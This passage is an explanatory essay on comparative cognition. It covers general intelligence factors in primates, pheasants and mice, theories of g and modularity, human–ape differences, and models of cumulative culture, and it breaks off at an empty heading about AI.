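Scientists have watched chimpanzees far more than they have watched most lemurs, and a species with more observers will yield more reports of every kind. That alone could create a common factor in the report counts. Reader and colleagues therefore adjusted the counts for the number of articles published on each species, and repeated the analysis with other measures of research effort. They also removed the effects of body mass and brain volume. In another check, they left out the great apes, in case observers are readier to see cleverness in them. The common factor still appeared in every analysis.

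The measures are still very uneven. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use in an earlier version of these data. Tool use therefore separates these few lineages from the rest but hardly distinguishes the others from one another.

Shared ancestry is another problem. If one ancestor of the great apes was both inventive and good with tools, its descendants would look like several separate cases of the two abilities evolving together, when it happened only once. The usual remedy, called independent contrasts, compares the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree instead of the species themselves. With this correction, the first component's share fell from 65% to 53%, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.41, so shared ancestry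 explains only part of the factor.

Field reports also record what animals do, which may be less than what they can do. Rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so a count of wild cases would give them a score of zero. Still, the field scores agree fairly well with the laboratory results. Among the 18 cases with both kinds of data, the factor from field reports correlated at 0.6 with the measure from Deaner's group, or about 0.48 after correcting for ancestry. Research effort could distort the field reports and unsuitable equipment could distort the experiments, but neither flaw would easily make the two agree. This agreement is the best evidence that primate species differ in something fairly general.

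### Self-control and brain size

A between-species factor might just reflect brain size. In 2014 MacLean and colleagues published the best-known comparison of brain size and performance, which tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes the study's two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it, and had to resist searching the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to reach around to the opening instead of grabbing at the food through the wall.

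Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and brain size relative to body size was a much weaker one. Primates with more varied diets also tended to do better, but the size of a species' social groups did not predict success.

Results from birds have since weakened the case for brain volume. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder task to great tits, which succeeded in 80% of trials, almost as often as apes and members of the crow family. A great tit's brain has 0.1% of the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) also reports ape-level performance in birds with much smaller brains. These results show that an animal can pass this test with a very small brain, though a few exceptions can't refute a correlation across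 36 species. Within a species, the link with diet can also be reversed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) reports that the pheasants that did poorly on the cylinder task and similar ones had more varied diets. This doesn't contradict the pattern across species, because a correlation across species need not hold within one.

It is also unclear what the tasks measure. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, whereas the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement that won't work. Some species may fail the cylinder task because they have no experience of transparent materials. Since both of MacLean's tasks test restraint, the results cannot show whether species good at restraint are also good at memory or tool use. The results suggest a possible cause of a between-species factor but are not evidence that one exists.

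### Species that trade places

Separate skills are easiest to see when one species beats another at one task but loses to it at a different one. *A Modular Mind?* looked for such reversals in 99 individuals of seven species: the four great apes, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The animals did up to 17 tasks in four domains: inhibition (restraint), memory for hidden food, transposition (following food under a cup as the cups change places), and support (choosing the cloth or string that will pull food closer).

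Capuchins did better than macaques in support and inhibition but worse in transposition. Spider monkeys stood out in support and orangutans in inhibition. The apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. In the best-fitting model, species differences that held across all domains accounted for 17% of the variance, differences specific to a domain accounted for another 17%, and the remaining 66% was error.

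The main weakness is that different people tested different species, and four of the six experimenters worked in only one domain. A species could therefore seem to have a special talent in one domain just because the experimenter there put the animals at ease. To check this, the researchers reanalysed only the three monkey species, which one person had tested, and the domain-specific share was still 13%.

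Although the paper argues for a partly modular mind, its estimates are close to those used to argue for general intelligence. If general and domain-specific differences are equally large, species' true abilities in any two domains correlate at 17 / (17 + 17), or 0.5. The first component of four such domains would explain (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 of the variance between species, or 62.5%, which is almost the share that Reader and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since both estimates are rough and the field data contain noise that this calculation leaves out. Still, the two groups disagree more about whether to emphasise the general or the domain-specific differences than about how large each is.

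The conflict with Deaner and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because they found no special aptitudes. One reason may be that their tasks included tool use and object discrimination, at which apes excel, but almost nothing on inhibition. Their collection also covered a much wider range of primates, including small lemurs and lorises. The seven species in the later study were all among the better performers, and general differences look smaller within such a narrow group.

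Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, avoided the problem of mismatched experiments by giving 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons the same 16 physical and social tasks that Herrmann and colleagues had given to apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. If chimpanzees had a large advantage in general ability, they should have done better across a wider range of tasks.

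But with so few monkeys, finding no difference is weak evidence that the species are equal. The macaques were on average less than three years old, which if anything should have lowered their scores. A more important problem is that the designers aimed the battery at skills in which humans excel. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may underestimate both the animals' abilities and the differences between species. If apes and monkeys both fail a task meant for children, their scores will be similar even if their abilities differ.

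Two species of mouse lemur, small primates that share a forest in Madagascar, each did better than the other on different tasks. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel, 2021) compared up to 120 grey mouse lemurs, which live in many habitats, with 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, which live in very few. The grey mouse lemurs were better at opening food boxes and learning a maze, while Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs learned faster which visual pattern marked the food. The two species have similar social lives and took the same tests, so mismatched methods can't explain the result. Motivation might explain part of it, because the grey mouse lemurs were also more persistent, which would help them open a food box.

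### Macphail's hypothesis

In 1982 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in either degree or kind. If a fish fails a test that a monkey passes, the fish might have trouble seeing the objects or making the right movement, or it might not care about the reward. Macphail argued that researchers should assume the two animals were equally intelligent until they had ruled out every such explanation.

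This caution was sometimes justified. In one experiment that Deaner and colleagues collected, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all ranked below macaques. The objects sat in plexiglass bins, which researchers later found to be highly distracting for some species. Species can still differ on average even if, as Macphail and others also stressed, individuals of a "low" species often outperform individuals of a "high" one. Similarly, many women are taller than many men, though men are taller on average.

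The evidence from primates weighs against the hypothesis. A distracting piece of equipment can explain one result, but great apes did better than monkeys and lemurs across many tasks with different materials and demands. The hypothesis would require a hidden disadvantage that affects monkeys and lemurs in nearly all of these tasks. Explaining the capuchin and macaque results would require at least two such disadvantages, working in opposite directions. However, Deaner and colleagues included only procedures in which some genera had performed differently, so they could test whether the differences were consistent, but their evidence overstates how often primates differ.

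The hypothesis is harder to test on distantly related animals, since nobody can be sure a task is equally fair to a fish and a monkey. Some results from birds fit it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports similar abilities in ravens and great apes, whose last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. But similar scores in two of the most capable groups do not show that all vertebrates are equal.

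### Ranking species on one scale

A single scale of general ability works reasonably well for primates that are far apart on it. Someone who knows only that one animal is an orangutan and the other a lemur can usually predict which will do better on a new laboratory task. For closer species, the order depends on the tasks. Macaques would rank above capuchins on a test battery full of transposition problems, but below them on one full of support problems.

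Scores on the scale do not rise steadily with relatedness to humans. Reader and colleagues found that high scores evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Apart from the apes, the major primate groups did not differ significantly in average score, even though Old World monkeys are more closely related to humans than New World monkeys or lemurs.

How often a ranking fails depends on the correlation between abilities. If species' levels in two domains follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, as the results for the seven primate species imply, then the better of two species in one domain has a 1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π, or two in three, chance of also being better in the other. A ranking based on one domain would therefore predict the order in another better than chance, but would still get about a third of all pairs wrong.

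## Does a common factor show a common mechanism?

A common factor in the test scores of mice or people does not by itself show that one general ability in each individual causes it. A common cause need not be an ability, and correlations can also arise without any single cause. The argument for a general ability is that scores on different tests rise and fall together, that things which do so usually have a common cause, and that the natural common cause of mental test scores is a mental ability.

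In a large sample of used cars, the condition of the brakes, headlights and heater would all correlate, because older cars tend to have more faults of every kind. A statistician could extract one factor from these measurements and use it to predict the condition of the windscreen wipers. But that factor would mostly reflect age, and no single part of a car does the braking, lighting and heating.

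Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in a published reply to Burkart and colleagues, suggest that harmful mutations could impair many mental abilities at once, much as age impairs many parts of a car. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to lower all of them. They therefore predict a common factor within most animal species, even those without any general intelligence. Ruben Arslan and colleagues make a similar argument in another reply, and point out that people's test scores also correlate with health and height. An ability to reason might explain the correlation with health but is unlikely to explain the one with height.

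### Spearman's single cause

Spearman's own explanation was the simplest. Each person has some amount of *g*, which Spearman compared to mental energy, and every test draws on it:

score = loading × *g* + ability specific to that test

The specific abilities are unrelated to one another, so two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*. Their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate at 0.4.

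The model also predicts a pattern among any four tests, A, B, C and D. The correlation of A with B multiplied by that of C with D should equal the correlation of A with C multiplied by that of B with D, because both products contain the same four loadings. Spearman came to treat this equality as the distinguishing mark of a single general factor.

### Thomson's overlapping samples

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear without any *g*. In his model, the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

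Ten processes are enough to see how this works. For each person, toss a coin for every process. If it lands heads, the process works well and adds a point to any test that uses it. Now let each of four tests use five processes picked at random. One possible draw is this:

| Test | Processes used | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5, 7, 9 | | | |
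| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.6 | | |
| C | 1, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| D | 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Tests A and B share processes 2, 5 and 7, whose coins add the same points to both scores. The remaining coins are independent, so the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6. All six correlations are positive. The first principal component accounts for 63% of the variance, and every test loads on it at 0.75 or more. Yet no process contributes to all four tests, and a person's luck with one process doesn't predict their luck with any other.

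If every test uses a fraction *p* of the processes, two tests will correlate at *p* on average. If one test uses a fraction *p* and the other a fraction *q*, the average correlation is √*p* × √*q*, a product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's model. With only ten processes, chance variation makes Spearman's equality inexact, but with thousands it holds almost exactly. The correlations that Spearman took as evidence for a single cause therefore fit Thomson's model equally well. Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.185 in animals, which Thomson's model would produce if each test used only 18.5% of an animal's processes.

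In Thomson's model, a person's factor score estimates how many of their processes work well. The score can predict performance on a new test without being a mechanism that solves problems, much as a school's average mark helps to predict a pupil's result without producing it.

### Mutualism and process overlap

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child who knows more words can follow harder explanations, which gives practice in reasoning. Better reasoning then helps the child work out the meanings of new words.

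Suppose vocabulary and reasoning would each grow to a limit if they developed alone, and that the two limits are uncorrelated and equally variable across children. Suppose also that each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other ability's final level. A child with limits of 10 and 20 then reaches about 14.6 and 22.9. Across many children, the two abilities correlate at (2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.38, even though the limits are uncorrelated. Burkart and colleagues add that larger brains take longer to mature, which would give abilities more time to strengthen each other. Mutualism might then produce a stronger common factor in large-brained species.

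Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who also replied to the article, propose process overlap theory. They agree that tests share processes, but they don't think the overlap is random. Many kinds of difficult tasks use executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, while only some use verbal or spatial processes. If a verbal and a spatial test each use ten equally important processes and share three executive ones, they will correlate at 0.3. Two verbal tests that also share four verbal processes will correlate at 0.7. The theory therefore explains why similar tests correlate more strongly than different ones, which a single cause cannot explain without additional factors.

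In people, working memory (holding and using information over a short time) shares nearly half its variance with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored answers. Kovacs and Conway conclude that fluid intelligence may be a real ability, but that *g* is a consequence of the correlations among tests. They compare *g* to socioeconomic status, an index that is calculated from income, education and similar measures but doesn't cause them.

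Genetic data have not settled whether the common factor reflects a common mechanism. James Lee and Christopher Chabris cite a human study that estimated the genetic correlation between *g* and mathematics at 0.74, and they argue that such results point to shared biological mechanisms. The results make it unlikely that the correlations are artefacts of testing, but harmful mutations, shared executive processes and Thomson's overlapping samples could also produce genetic correlations.

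### Pheasants and the choice of tasks

Animal studies can at least show how little it takes to produce a common factor. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports results for 111 pheasant chicks on four tasks that all tested the same kind of learning. Each chick chose between two covered wells ringed in different colours, and one colour marked a mealworm. After 50 choices between green and blue, the researchers switched the rewarded colour for another 50. They then repeated both stages with yellow and pink.

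One factor explained 36% of the variance and was stronger than the factors that appeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. They called it *a*, for associative learning, to distinguish it from *g*. General factors reported in mice explain a similar share, so a test battery with almost no variety can produce a factor of the usual size. Many animal batteries consist mostly of tasks in which the animal learns which cue predicts food or danger, so their factors might also reflect little more than associative learning.

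Even calling the factor *a* may overstate what it measures. If one learning ability explained the factor, the first green–blue task and the first yellow–pink task should have correlated well, because they differed only in colour and order, but their correlation was 0.06. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between the two green–blue tasks, so part of the factor may reflect how easily a chick could tell green from blue.

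van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, tested a wider range of skills. The nine tasks included remembering which of ten wells held food, catching a worm on the moving hand of a clock, and reaching into a transparent tube from the end instead of pecking at its side. Only 31 chicks completed every trial, apparently from the same group of 200 that took part in the colour study, so the two results are not independent.

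With all nine tasks, the first factor explained 24% of the variance, no more than expected by chance. The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and in 14 of them the first factor was stronger than expected by chance, explaining 29–36% of the variance. A team that had used only one of those 14 sets might have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

The details make that interpretation unlikely. Eight of the 14 sets included the transparent tube, and in all eight it loaded in the opposite direction from most of the other tasks. Chicks that were quick to catch the moving worm and adapt to a new rewarded colour pecked more at the tube wall. A factor on which doing well at one task goes with doing badly at another is not a general ability. Van Horik and colleagues suggest a trade-off between acting fast and holding back, but with so few birds this is only a possibility.

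### Hunger, fear and attention

Motivation could also create a common factor. Every pheasant task used mealworms as the reward, so a chick that was keener on them might have tried harder throughout. The colour study reduced this risk by counting correct choices instead of measuring speed, but couldn't eliminate it. In marmosets and their relatives, researchers have already mistaken a difference in motivation for one in ability. Females had seemed better than males at solving problems, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for whether the males were attending to the test.

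Mice provide better evidence because their test batteries use different motives, so hunger alone can't explain why the scores correlate. In 2006 Matzel and colleagues took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and stress reactions. Physical fitness and direct measures of fear did not explain the common factor. More exploratory mice did learn better, but later experiments suggested that exploring more does not by itself improve learning. Anti-anxiety drugs and early exposure to new surroundings both made mice explore more without raising their scores.

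Selective attention, the ability to respond to one cue and ignore a conflicting one, is a stronger candidate. In one study of 27 mice, it correlated with the common factor more closely than memory capacity did, and much more closely than memory duration did.

Experiments that train one process are more informative than correlations, because the rival accounts predict different results. If Spearman was right, raising *g* should raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. In Thomson's model, improving one small process would barely affect any test. Mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability will gradually spread to others. If Kovacs and Conway are right, training an executive process should help with many difficult tasks, while training a purely spatial skill should help with few.

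In 2010 Light and colleagues trained the working memory of mice. Such training typically uses mazes with several arms, in which a mouse must remember where it has already been. According to Burkart and colleagues, the trained mice then scored higher on the general learning factor, largely because their selective attention had improved. Training that demanded less attention produced a smaller benefit, and training only simple memory span produced none.

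This pattern fits process overlap theory best. It also fits Spearman's account if *g* is largely attention, and it doesn't rule out mutualism. It counts against the idea that the common factor in mice reflects only the general condition of many separate modules, because practice at a maze task would not repair harmful mutations.

But the study had only 29 mice, and an effect of training doesn't show why untrained mice differ. Similarly, fertiliser improves every crop in a field even if sunlight caused the original differences between them. Results in people are less encouraging. Arslan and colleagues cite a review that concluded existing studies could not establish that training one mental skill improves very different ones.

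### The case for many modules

Some researchers start from how minds evolved rather than from test scores. Fodor applied the idea of a module mainly to perception and language, and thought that reasoning and belief worked differently. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that much more of the mind is specialised. The theory that the whole mind consists of modules is called massive modularity.

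They argue that natural selection rewards solutions to particular problems, such as finding food, avoiding poison or choosing a mate. A problem that recurs over many generations favours a specialised mechanism, because such a mechanism is fast and needs little learning. A completely general learner would have to discover which details matter and which actions to try from countless possibilities, often with few examples and little time. An animal that had to learn from scratch that predators are dangerous might be killed the first time it met one. Modules might also evolve more easily, because evolution could add or change one without disrupting the rest.

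Taste aversion in rats is one of the best examples of specialised learning. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water that came with flashes of light and clicks. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, whereas rats that received electric shocks did the opposite. A learning mechanism that treated all cues alike would have linked either cue with either outcome. The bias makes sense in nature, where food is a likely cause of sickness and sights and sounds are more likely to warn of an attack.

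The excellent memory for places in food-storing birds is another specialised ability. Van Horik and colleagues note that spatial tasks loaded weakly on the factors in pheasants, which do not store food, but strongly in a study of North Island robins, which do. A specialised memory would be expected to produce this kind of difference, though comparing two species tested by different teams is weak evidence.

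Neither case shows that a mind consists only of modules. Rats inherit a readiness to link taste with sickness, but they still have to learn which taste made them ill. Burkart and colleagues treat taste aversion as an inborn guide to learning, not a module that runs all the way from perception to response. They also dispute that modular minds evolve more easily, because direct links between one behaviour and one dedicated group of nerve cells are rare even in invertebrates, and new abilities seem mostly to reuse existing tissue. David Lewis and colleagues reply that a module is a mechanism with a specialised function and need not occupy its own patch of brain. Their correction is fair, but it makes modules harder to detect.

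### Inborn and learned modules together

Burkart and colleagues propose that minds combine primary (inborn) modules with secondary ones, which animals build through general learning and practice. A kitten's tendency to pounce on small moving objects is inborn. Chimpanzees learn to see a stick as a possible tool if their community uses stick tools, but genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not.

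If this is right, general ability could exist without a common factor. If some apprentices trained as cooks and others as carpenters, their scores on tests of cooking and carpentry would correlate negatively, even if they all learned by the same general means. Animals with different upbringings could also specialise, so Burkart and colleagues recommend testing individuals with similar experience and avoiding tasks such as tool use that depend heavily on practice.

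Researchers might separate inborn from learned modules by following skills as they develop, comparing populations, and raising young animals with foster parents from another species or group. If a fostered animal behaves like its foster family, it must have learned the behaviour. In one experiment, growing up with different companions changed how readily young macaques made peace after fights, a tendency researchers had considered typical of each species.

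Burkart and colleagues also list tests of whether a common factor reflects reasoning and flexibility. The factor should correlate with independent measures of executive processes, training those processes should raise it, and it should predict success on unusually difficult problems. By 2017 researchers had found all three in rodents. They had not yet run two demanding tests in either rodents or primates: whether animals with higher scores are better at transferring solutions between domains, and whether the factor predicts success in real life.

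Charles Locurto considers the last test essential. In people, *g* predicts performance at school and work, but most animal studies show only that it predicts performance on other laboratory tasks. Two small studies of bowerbirds have come closest to a real-life test. The factor correlated with mating success in the study of 21 males but not in the study of 11.

Other commentators object to the contrast between general intelligence and fixed modules. Marc Hauser argues that few researchers believe animals are bundles of fixed modules, and that specialised systems such as birdsong also depend on experience. Lewis and colleagues add that specialised mechanisms can learn, so the fact that an animal learned a skill does not show that a general ability produced it.

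Ivo Jacobs and Peter Gärdenfors would replace the two categories with a scale. They use the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched duckling learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother. Imprinting resembles a typical inborn module in that it is quick, has one purpose and appears in every duckling. But the duckling learns what to follow, and experiments have shown that it can even learn to tell whether two objects are the same or different. Similarly, a kitten's pounce may be inborn, but the kitten can hold it back and remember where its prey disappeared.

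### One factor or many modules?

A common factor could appear in minds made entirely of modules and be absent from minds that rely on general learning, so the choice between "one factor" and "many modules" is a false one.

Researchers disagree about how many tasks each process serves and how far an improvement in it spreads. In mice, attention seems to serve a range of learning tasks, and training it seems to help with several of them. This is evidence for a partly general mechanism, but not for one involved in everything a mouse does. By 2017 nobody had run comparable training experiments in non-human primates, so the common factors reported in tamarins and chimpanzees could have any of these causes.

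## Is human intelligence different in degree or in kind?

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and other animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Most researchers who compare animal minds have agreed. On this view, great apes rank above lemurs on a rough scale, and humans are much further up the same scale. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue for a difference in kind. They accept that human brains evolved from those of other primates without any unbridgeable gap, but they think humans gained a way of representing the world that no other living animal has, which would be a threshold in mechanism.

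The proposed difference is the ability to reason about relations between relations. Many animals can learn that two pictures look alike, which is a relation they can see. A preschool child can also understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs, or nests like doghouses. Penn and colleagues believe this ability underlies much else that seems uniquely human, including grammar, logic, and explanations that appeal to invisible things such as forces or other people's beliefs.

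### A test of relational reasoning

Researchers often test this ability with relational matching. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mismatched pair, CD. If it first sees a mismatched pair, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. The choices never include a shape from the first pair, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same shape. Three orangutans and a gorilla have passed a version with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays.

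Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without comparing relations, by choosing the display whose variety is closest to the sample's. One measure of variety is entropy, which is log₂ *n* bits for a display of *n* different icons. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits and two have 1 bit, while identical icons have 0 however many there are. If researchers cut the number of icons from sixteen to two, an animal that relies on variety should do worse, but only when the icons differ.

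Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001. When they cut the number of icons, two baboons' accuracy fell to chance on trials where the icons differed but held steady on trials where they were identical. The change made little difference to two people who took the same test.

The experiment is good evidence of how two baboons solved one task, but it doesn't show that no animal could solve it another way. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might develop more relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, suggests that the gap may come from external symbol systems, such as language. Gentner and Christie (2008) argue that people have both an inborn capacity for relational thought and a language that can express relations, and that each strengthens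 the other.

Some later evidence supports the emphasis on symbols. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" compare relations more easily, and children under four can often compare them only when an adult supplies a word for the relation. If a word can make such a difference, at least part of the gap between humans and other animals comes from what humans learn rather than from a mechanism other animals lack.

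### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two other explanations. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should outperform apes only on social tasks, because they have not yet absorbed much of their culture's knowledge.

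The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. (A later analysis of the same chimpanzees and children produced the separate factors described earlier.) The table shows the average percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
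| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children's lead was very uneven across tasks, which counts against the simplest version of the general intelligence explanation. But the contrast between physical and social tasks is less clear than it looks from the averages. One of the four causality tasks was a single trial of using a stick to reach a reward, in which 74% of chimpanzees succeeded compared with 23% of children. On the other three, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. The test of learning from a demonstration also had only three trials, but it made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points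 to 20.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's advantage may be in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to the theory of Penn and colleagues. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because the experimenters were human, though earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference between human and ape partners.

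The chimpanzees were also much older, ten years on average, while the children were two and a half and had been talking for only about a year. The study shows where children pull ahead first, but the equal scores don't mean that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world.

### More of the same capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the difference is one of quantity. They argue that human brains can store more information and, in a given time, pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They call the rival theories "silver bullets" because each explains the difference by one special ability, such as language, social reasoning or relational reasoning.

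One candidate for a difference in kind is recursion, the ability to put one structure inside another of the same kind, as when "It is raining" becomes part of "Mary thinks that it is raining". Macaques do not readily organise sequences into such hierarchies, but they can learn to with extra training, and crows and their relatives do at least as well. People also struggle to understand sentences like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore think memory limits how deeply any species can nest structures.

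Differences in learning speed also appear in tasks with no obvious link to language or social life. In one, the learner must pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys took about 3,500 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees about 2,200, while children aged three to five took about 200.

A gradual increase in capacity could still produce a threshold in performance. A learner that can hold three items in mind might register AB or ABA, but the repetition in ABAB appears only with the fourth item. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the idea with a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the sequence it describes. With room for fewer than four or five items, the model found hardly any such rules and could only memorise the sequences. One or two extra items of memory might therefore let a species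 learn a whole class of patterns.

The biological basis could be the number of neurons. Human brains are about three times the size of great apes' brains, and Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the main cause was a longer period of neuron production before birth. Birds provide some support. Robson (2021) reports in *Clever creatures* that crows and their relatives pack neurons so densely that their forebrains contain at least as many as those of some primates with much larger brains. This could explain why ravens perform so much like apes.

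The uneven results from Herrmann's team are the strongest evidence against this account, because a general increase in capacity should help with physical tasks too. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning by watching is especially demanding, since the learner can't control the pace. That is plausible, but almost any task humans excel at could be called demanding after the fact. An independent measure of capacity would solve this problem, but they concede that capacity is hard to measure directly.

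Some chimpanzees also have better memories than the account might suggest. After a year of practice, they could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. With six numerals, they scored 65%, compared with 80% for people. If room for four or five items were enough to discover complex rules, these chimpanzees should have had enough. Remembering positions may require less than comparing relations, but if so, the number of items they can hold in memory is not the whole explanation.

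### Culture that accumulates

Brain capacity alone also doesn't explain when human achievements happened. *Homo sapiens* was making sophisticated stone tools 160,000 years ago, but elaborate, standardised tool kits became common only about 40,000 years ago, and farming and industry came much later. Brains can hardly have improved enough in the last few centuries to explain satellites. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from people sharing information in communities and across generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023).

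Other animals have traditions, and researchers have identified 39 in chimpanzees alone. Human culture is unusual because it is cumulative. People improve and combine what they inherit until they have technology that no one could have invented alone.

In Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, a simple model shows how a small gain in the accuracy of copying could have a large effect. Suppose a fraction *x* of adults have a skill, such as cracking nuts. Each young animal watches *n* adults chosen at random. If an adult has the skill, the young animal learns it from that adult with probability *p*, the fidelity of copying. It fails to learn from any one adult with probability 1 − *px*, so the fraction with the skill in the next generation is

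1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ.

When the skill is rare, this is approximately *npx*. Each skilled animal passes the skill to about *np* others, so the skill spreads if *np* is greater than 1 and dies out otherwise. This is a threshold in feedback, with the same critical value as in an epidemic. If each animal learns from one adult, only perfect copying can sustain the skill.

With two adults to learn from, the critical fidelity is 0.5. Above it, the fraction with the skill settles at (2*p* − 1)/*p*².

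| Fidelity of copying | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population that keeps the skill | 0% | 0% | 33% | 56% | 82% | 99% |

At a copying fidelity of 0.45, a skill that every adult has at the start survives in only 13% of the population after ten generations and 4% after twenty. At 0.55, a third of the population keeps the skill indefinitely. In a small population any skill eventually disappears by chance, but Enquist and colleagues found that slightly better copying could make a short-lived skill "virtually immortal".

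In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated what happens when skills last long enough for a population to build on them. At each of 5,000 steps, the population invented a simple skill from scratch, combined two skills, modified one, or lost one. They used a low rate of loss to represent accurate copying. When the probability of a loss fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number of skills and their complexity jumped. The rate of loss alone explained 75% of the variance in a combined measure of cumulative culture, while the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

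Part of that jump is arithmetic. In the main version of the model, every step that is not a loss can add a skill, so gains and losses balance at a loss rate of 0.5. At 0.4, the population gains an average of up to 0.2 skills per step, or about 1,000 over the whole simulation. The rate of loss was also the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied all the rates independently, but the critical value of 0.5 reflects how they set up the model.

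The threshold differs in other models. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) simulated brains and culture evolving together. Social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions only if fidelity exceeded 0.85, and the threshold was close to 1 when most individuals started out learning alone. Lewis and Laland noted that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species, so these models show that a threshold is possible but not that our ancestors crossed one. *Culture without copying or selection* also questions whether fidelity is a fixed property of a way of learning, because fidelity can depend on what is being copied.

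Experiments with people support the general idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which each participant improves an object, such as a paper aeroplane, and passes it on to the next. Improvements accumulate more readily when participants can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are larger or partly connected. But larger groups may not always do better. In the simulations of *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, large populations tended to lose their advantage when skills had many interacting parts.

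Simple forms of cumulative culture may not be uniquely human. Pigeons that fly with more experienced partners improve their routes over successive generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this in simulated birds without sophisticated communication or thought.

Apes raised with access to human culture provide the best evidence that culture does not fully explain human intelligence. One project compared a child and a bonobo who had both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.9 to 3.2 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. This is only one pair, but other apes with years of language training also produced very short utterances. Individual human minds must therefore have something that makes human culture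 possible, whether greater capacity, a new mechanism or both.

The three accounts are compatible in this respect. Gradual improvements in memory or relational reasoning could have made teaching and language more accurate, and copying could then have become accurate enough for culture to begin accumulating. In that case, the difference between individual humans and apes could be largely one of degree, even though only humans have a civilisation.

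### From human evolution to AI

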